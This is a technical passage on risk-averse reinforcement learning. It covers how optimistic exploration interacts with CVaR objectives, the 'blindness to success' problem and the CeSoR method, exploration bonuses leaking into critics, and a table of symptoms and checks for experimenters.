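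The machine-replacement task of Keramati and colleagues is a good test problem because its best CVaR policy can be computed exactly. The mean and CVaR objectives differ only in the last state, where keeping the machine is better on average but replacing it gives a better CVaR, so the exploration problem is the same for both. The earlier steps cost almost nothing, so an agent gains little from remembering past costs.

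The final decision is easier for the risk-averse agent. At α = 0.25, the two actions' CVaRs differ by about 10, and roughly eight trials of keeping the machine in the last state separate them by two standard errors. Separating the means by the same margin takes about 100 trials. If the CVaR agents learn more slowly here, the difficulty of estimating CVaR at a small α is not the reason.

The experimenter should record four things at regular intervals:

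- The CVaR and the mean return of the greedy policy, without bonuses or random actions. These evaluation episodes should stay out of the training data. The mean matters because an agent can get a tolerable CVaR by avoiding the task altogether.
- The number of visits to each action, especially in the state where the two objectives disagree.
- The number of bad outcomes during training, using a threshold fixed in advance.
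- The epistemic and aleatoric estimates for a few fixed states and actions. The first should shrink with visits, and the second should approach the true noise, which the experimenter knows in a small problem.

To compare the two objectives, score each agent on its own objective, with 0 for a simple reference policy and 1 for the computed optimum. If S is this score, the interaction is

$$I=\big(S_{\text{CVaR, on}}-S_{\text{CVaR, off}}\big)-\big(S_{\text{mean, on}}-S_{\text{mean, off}}\big)$$

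where "on" and "off" refer to optimism. A negative value means that optimism helps the risk-averse agent less than the risk-neutral one, which is the sign of interference. These invented scores illustrate four possible results:

| Mean, off | Mean, on | CVaR, off | CVaR, on | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | CVaR is harder to learn, but there is no interference |
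| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Risk aversion cancels most of the benefit of optimism |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 | Optimism makes the risk-averse agent worse |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.4 | Risk aversion hinders exploration, and optimism makes up for it |

Visit counts help locate the problem. If the optimistic CVaR agent rarely reaches the last state while the optimistic mean agent often does, risk aversion is suppressing exploration. If both agents reach it equally often but the CVaR agent still keeps the machine there, the CVaR agent has the data it needs but is learning the wrong policy from them.

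The interaction combines the mean scores of four agents, so its standard error is twice that of one agent's mean score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten runs per agent give the interaction a standard error of 0.19. Even an interaction of −0.4 would then be about two standard errors from zero. With 40 runs per agent, the standard error falls to 0.095.

### How many evaluation episodes

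In a small problem, the experimenter can compute a policy's CVaR from the known probabilities. Otherwise, the experimenter must estimate it from sampled episodes, and the estimate depends on the few in the tail. The table gives the number of episodes needed for a standard error of a tenth of the return's standard deviation, assuming normally distributed returns.

| α | Tail outcomes in 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed |
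|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 610 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2,100 |

Estimating CVaR takes many more episodes when disasters are rare. Suppose a policy returns 0 in 0.5% of episodes and 10 otherwise, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5. With 1,000 episodes, the tail contains ten outcomes, and each additional zero lowers the estimate by 1. The standard error is about 2.2, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 20,000 episodes.

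These figures apply to one trained policy. Two runs of the same algorithm may learn different policies, so more evaluation episodes cannot replace more training runs. The experimenter should compute the CVaR of each run separately and then average the results. If all the episodes were pooled first, one failed run could supply every episode in the tail, and the CVaR would not show how the other runs performed.

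### Blindness to success

Risk aversion can prevent an agent from learning from its own successes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success". They studied policy-gradient methods for CVaR, which run a batch of N episodes and update the policy using only the worst αN. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, that leaves 20. The update is

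$$\nabla\hat J_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q_\alpha}(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$$

Here R_i is the return of episode i, q̂_α is the batch's α-quantile, and π(τ_i) is the product of the probabilities of the actions taken in that episode. The weight R_i − q̂_α is never positive, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces actions in good ones.

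Learning can stop completely if many episodes have the same low return. Suppose a quarter of all episodes return exactly −32, the worst possible result. The worst 5% then all equal the quantile, so their weights are zero, and the update ignores everything better. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. If the share β of tied episodes exceeds α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

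$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch, the bound is about 1 in 80 million even after a million updates. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out an escape from a narrow barrier.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the original version of the guarded maze. The agent earns 16 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, up to 32. A guard is present on the short route in 20% of episodes and imposes an average penalty of 32. They call this uncertainty "epistemic", but it is aleatoric in the usual sense, because the agent cannot learn to predict the guard. An agent trained with GCVaR, the standard CVaR method, soon learned to avoid the short route. At one point up to half the episodes in a batch took the long route, the best route for CVaR, but none of them was ever among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst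 episodes in most batches all returned −32, and learning stalled.

An exploration bonus might not help here, because the agent had already found the right route and the update discarded the evidence. Larger batches don't help either. Greenberg and colleagues instead proposed CeSoR, which starts with α at 1, so the agent first learns from all episodes, and lowers α to its final value over the first 80% of training. It also samples difficult conditions, such as episodes with a guard, more often and reweights the results to correct for this. In this maze, a fifth of the episodes keep the original conditions.

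Both changes were necessary. Lowering α gradually, without the extra difficult episodes, taught the agent the short route. By the time α was small enough to make it cautious, the agent no longer tried the long route. With the difficult episodes but a fixed α, the agent was as blind as under GCVaR. The table shows the final results in the maze:

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
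| Policy gradient for the mean | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN for the mean | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when choosing actions after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training too | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

GCVaR has a much better CVaR than the agents that maximise the mean, although it never learned to reach the goal. An experimenter who recorded only CVaR might mistake this result for successful caution.

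In a driving game at α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. In a server-allocation task, it reduced this cost by 17% compared with GCVaR and 44% compared with a risk-neutral agent, while its average cost was only 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. It also works only with policy-gradient methods, and its schedule for α is a heuristic.

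The QR-DQN results suggest that value-based agents can have a similar problem. These agents can learn from good episodes, but a cautious policy may rarely produce them. Optimism should be more useful here, and the later ORAC experiment supports this. WCSAC often took neither route, which the experimenters attribute to overestimated costs on the long route. Optimistic exploration usually corrected the problem. However, the experimenters had made the maze easier to explore than the original by adding a small reward in one corner to draw agents toward the long route.

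### Bonuses that leak into the final policy

Optimism can also make the final policy less cautious. In the algorithm of Keramati and colleagues, the critic's training target includes the optimistic shift, so the critic learns a distribution that is too favourable. Leaving out the shift when choosing actions does not remove that learned optimism.

Suppose an action leads to a state where the only option is the earlier risky action, with p = 0.2. After 100 visits with c = 0.4, the shift is 0.04, so the critic learns a 16% chance of a zero for the first action. This raises that action's estimated CVaR at α = 0.25 from 2 to 3.6. The agent would then choose it over a sure return of 3, even with the shift turned off. The error fades with more visits, but training may end before it has faded enough to correct the choice.

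In the method of Mavrin and colleagues, the bonus affects the target only through the choice of the next action. The critic then learns the returns of an exploring agent, which can make the final policy look more dangerous than it is. For example, suppose the final policy always takes the safe action, which returns 5, but the exploring agent takes the risky one 10% of the time. The critic learns a mean of 5.3 and, at α = 0.05, a CVaR of 3. A risk-averse agent may then avoid the state because of a risk that comes only from its own exploration.

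Optimism can also interfere with risk aversion when an agent tracks a residual budget. Only real rewards should change the budget. If the agent subtracts its exploration bonus along with the reward, it treats the bonus as reward already earned. In the earlier two-step problem, an agent with a budget of 1.5 should gamble after a first reward of 0, but subtracting a bonus of 1 would reduce the remaining budget to 0.5 and make the agent play safe.

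Removing optimism from all training targets would stop the first leak, but the optimism would then no longer draw the agent toward distant states. Separate critics avoid this trade-off:

1. A behaviour critic trains on optimistic targets and chooses actions during training.
2. The agent stores every transition with its real reward, without a bonus.
3. An evaluation critic trains on the same transitions without optimism. Its targets assume that the next action is the one it would choose itself by CVaR.
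4. The final policy uses only the evaluation critic.

This is simplest with single-step targets, because multi-step targets also include the behaviour policy's exploratory actions. The evaluation critic also needs data on the actions it rates highest. If the behaviour policy never takes them, the critic's errors about them go uncorrected, so the agent should sometimes follow the evaluation policy during training. The second critic adds computation but needs no additional experience.

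ORAC has a simpler form of this separation. Its optimistic policy only collects data, while the critics and the target policy train as in WCSAC. The permitted shift in the optimistic policy's actions also shrinks to zero by the end of training. To check whether bonuses have affected an existing agent's risk estimates, an experimenter can train a new critic on the stored data without bonuses, then compare the two critics' CVaR estimates and the resulting policies.

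### Symptoms and checks

Several problems can produce the same low score, so the experimenter should check for specific causes before changing the algorithm.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes occur, but the policy never adopts them | Blindness to success | Count the successful episodes that each update uses |
| The critic's CVaR is higher than the greedy policy's measured CVaR | Optimistic targets leaking into the critic | Retrain a critic on the stored data without bonuses |
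| The critic's CVaR is lower than the measured CVaR | Exploratory actions in the targets | Use the final policy's actions in the targets |
| The agent keeps exploring a noisy action after many visits | Noise mistaken for ignorance | See whether the epistemic estimate falls as visits increase |
| Exploration stops while the critics still disagree about CVaR | A bonus based on the mean | Compare the bonus with the spread of the critics' CVaRs |
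| Bad outcomes accumulate, but an action keeps the highest possible value | The tail ignored at low counts | See whether the optimistic shift is still larger than α |
| The CVaR agents learn slowly with or without optimism | The price of a small α | Repeat the test with a larger α |
| The agent takes too many risks and learning is unstable | Poorly balanced weights on the two uncertainties; Malekzadeh and colleagues blame adding them | Change one weight at a time |
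| Both CVaR agents settle below the computed optimum | A policy that cannot use past rewards | Add a residual budget |
| The ranking of the agents changes between evaluations | Too few tail outcomes or training runs | Add evaluation episodes, then training runs |
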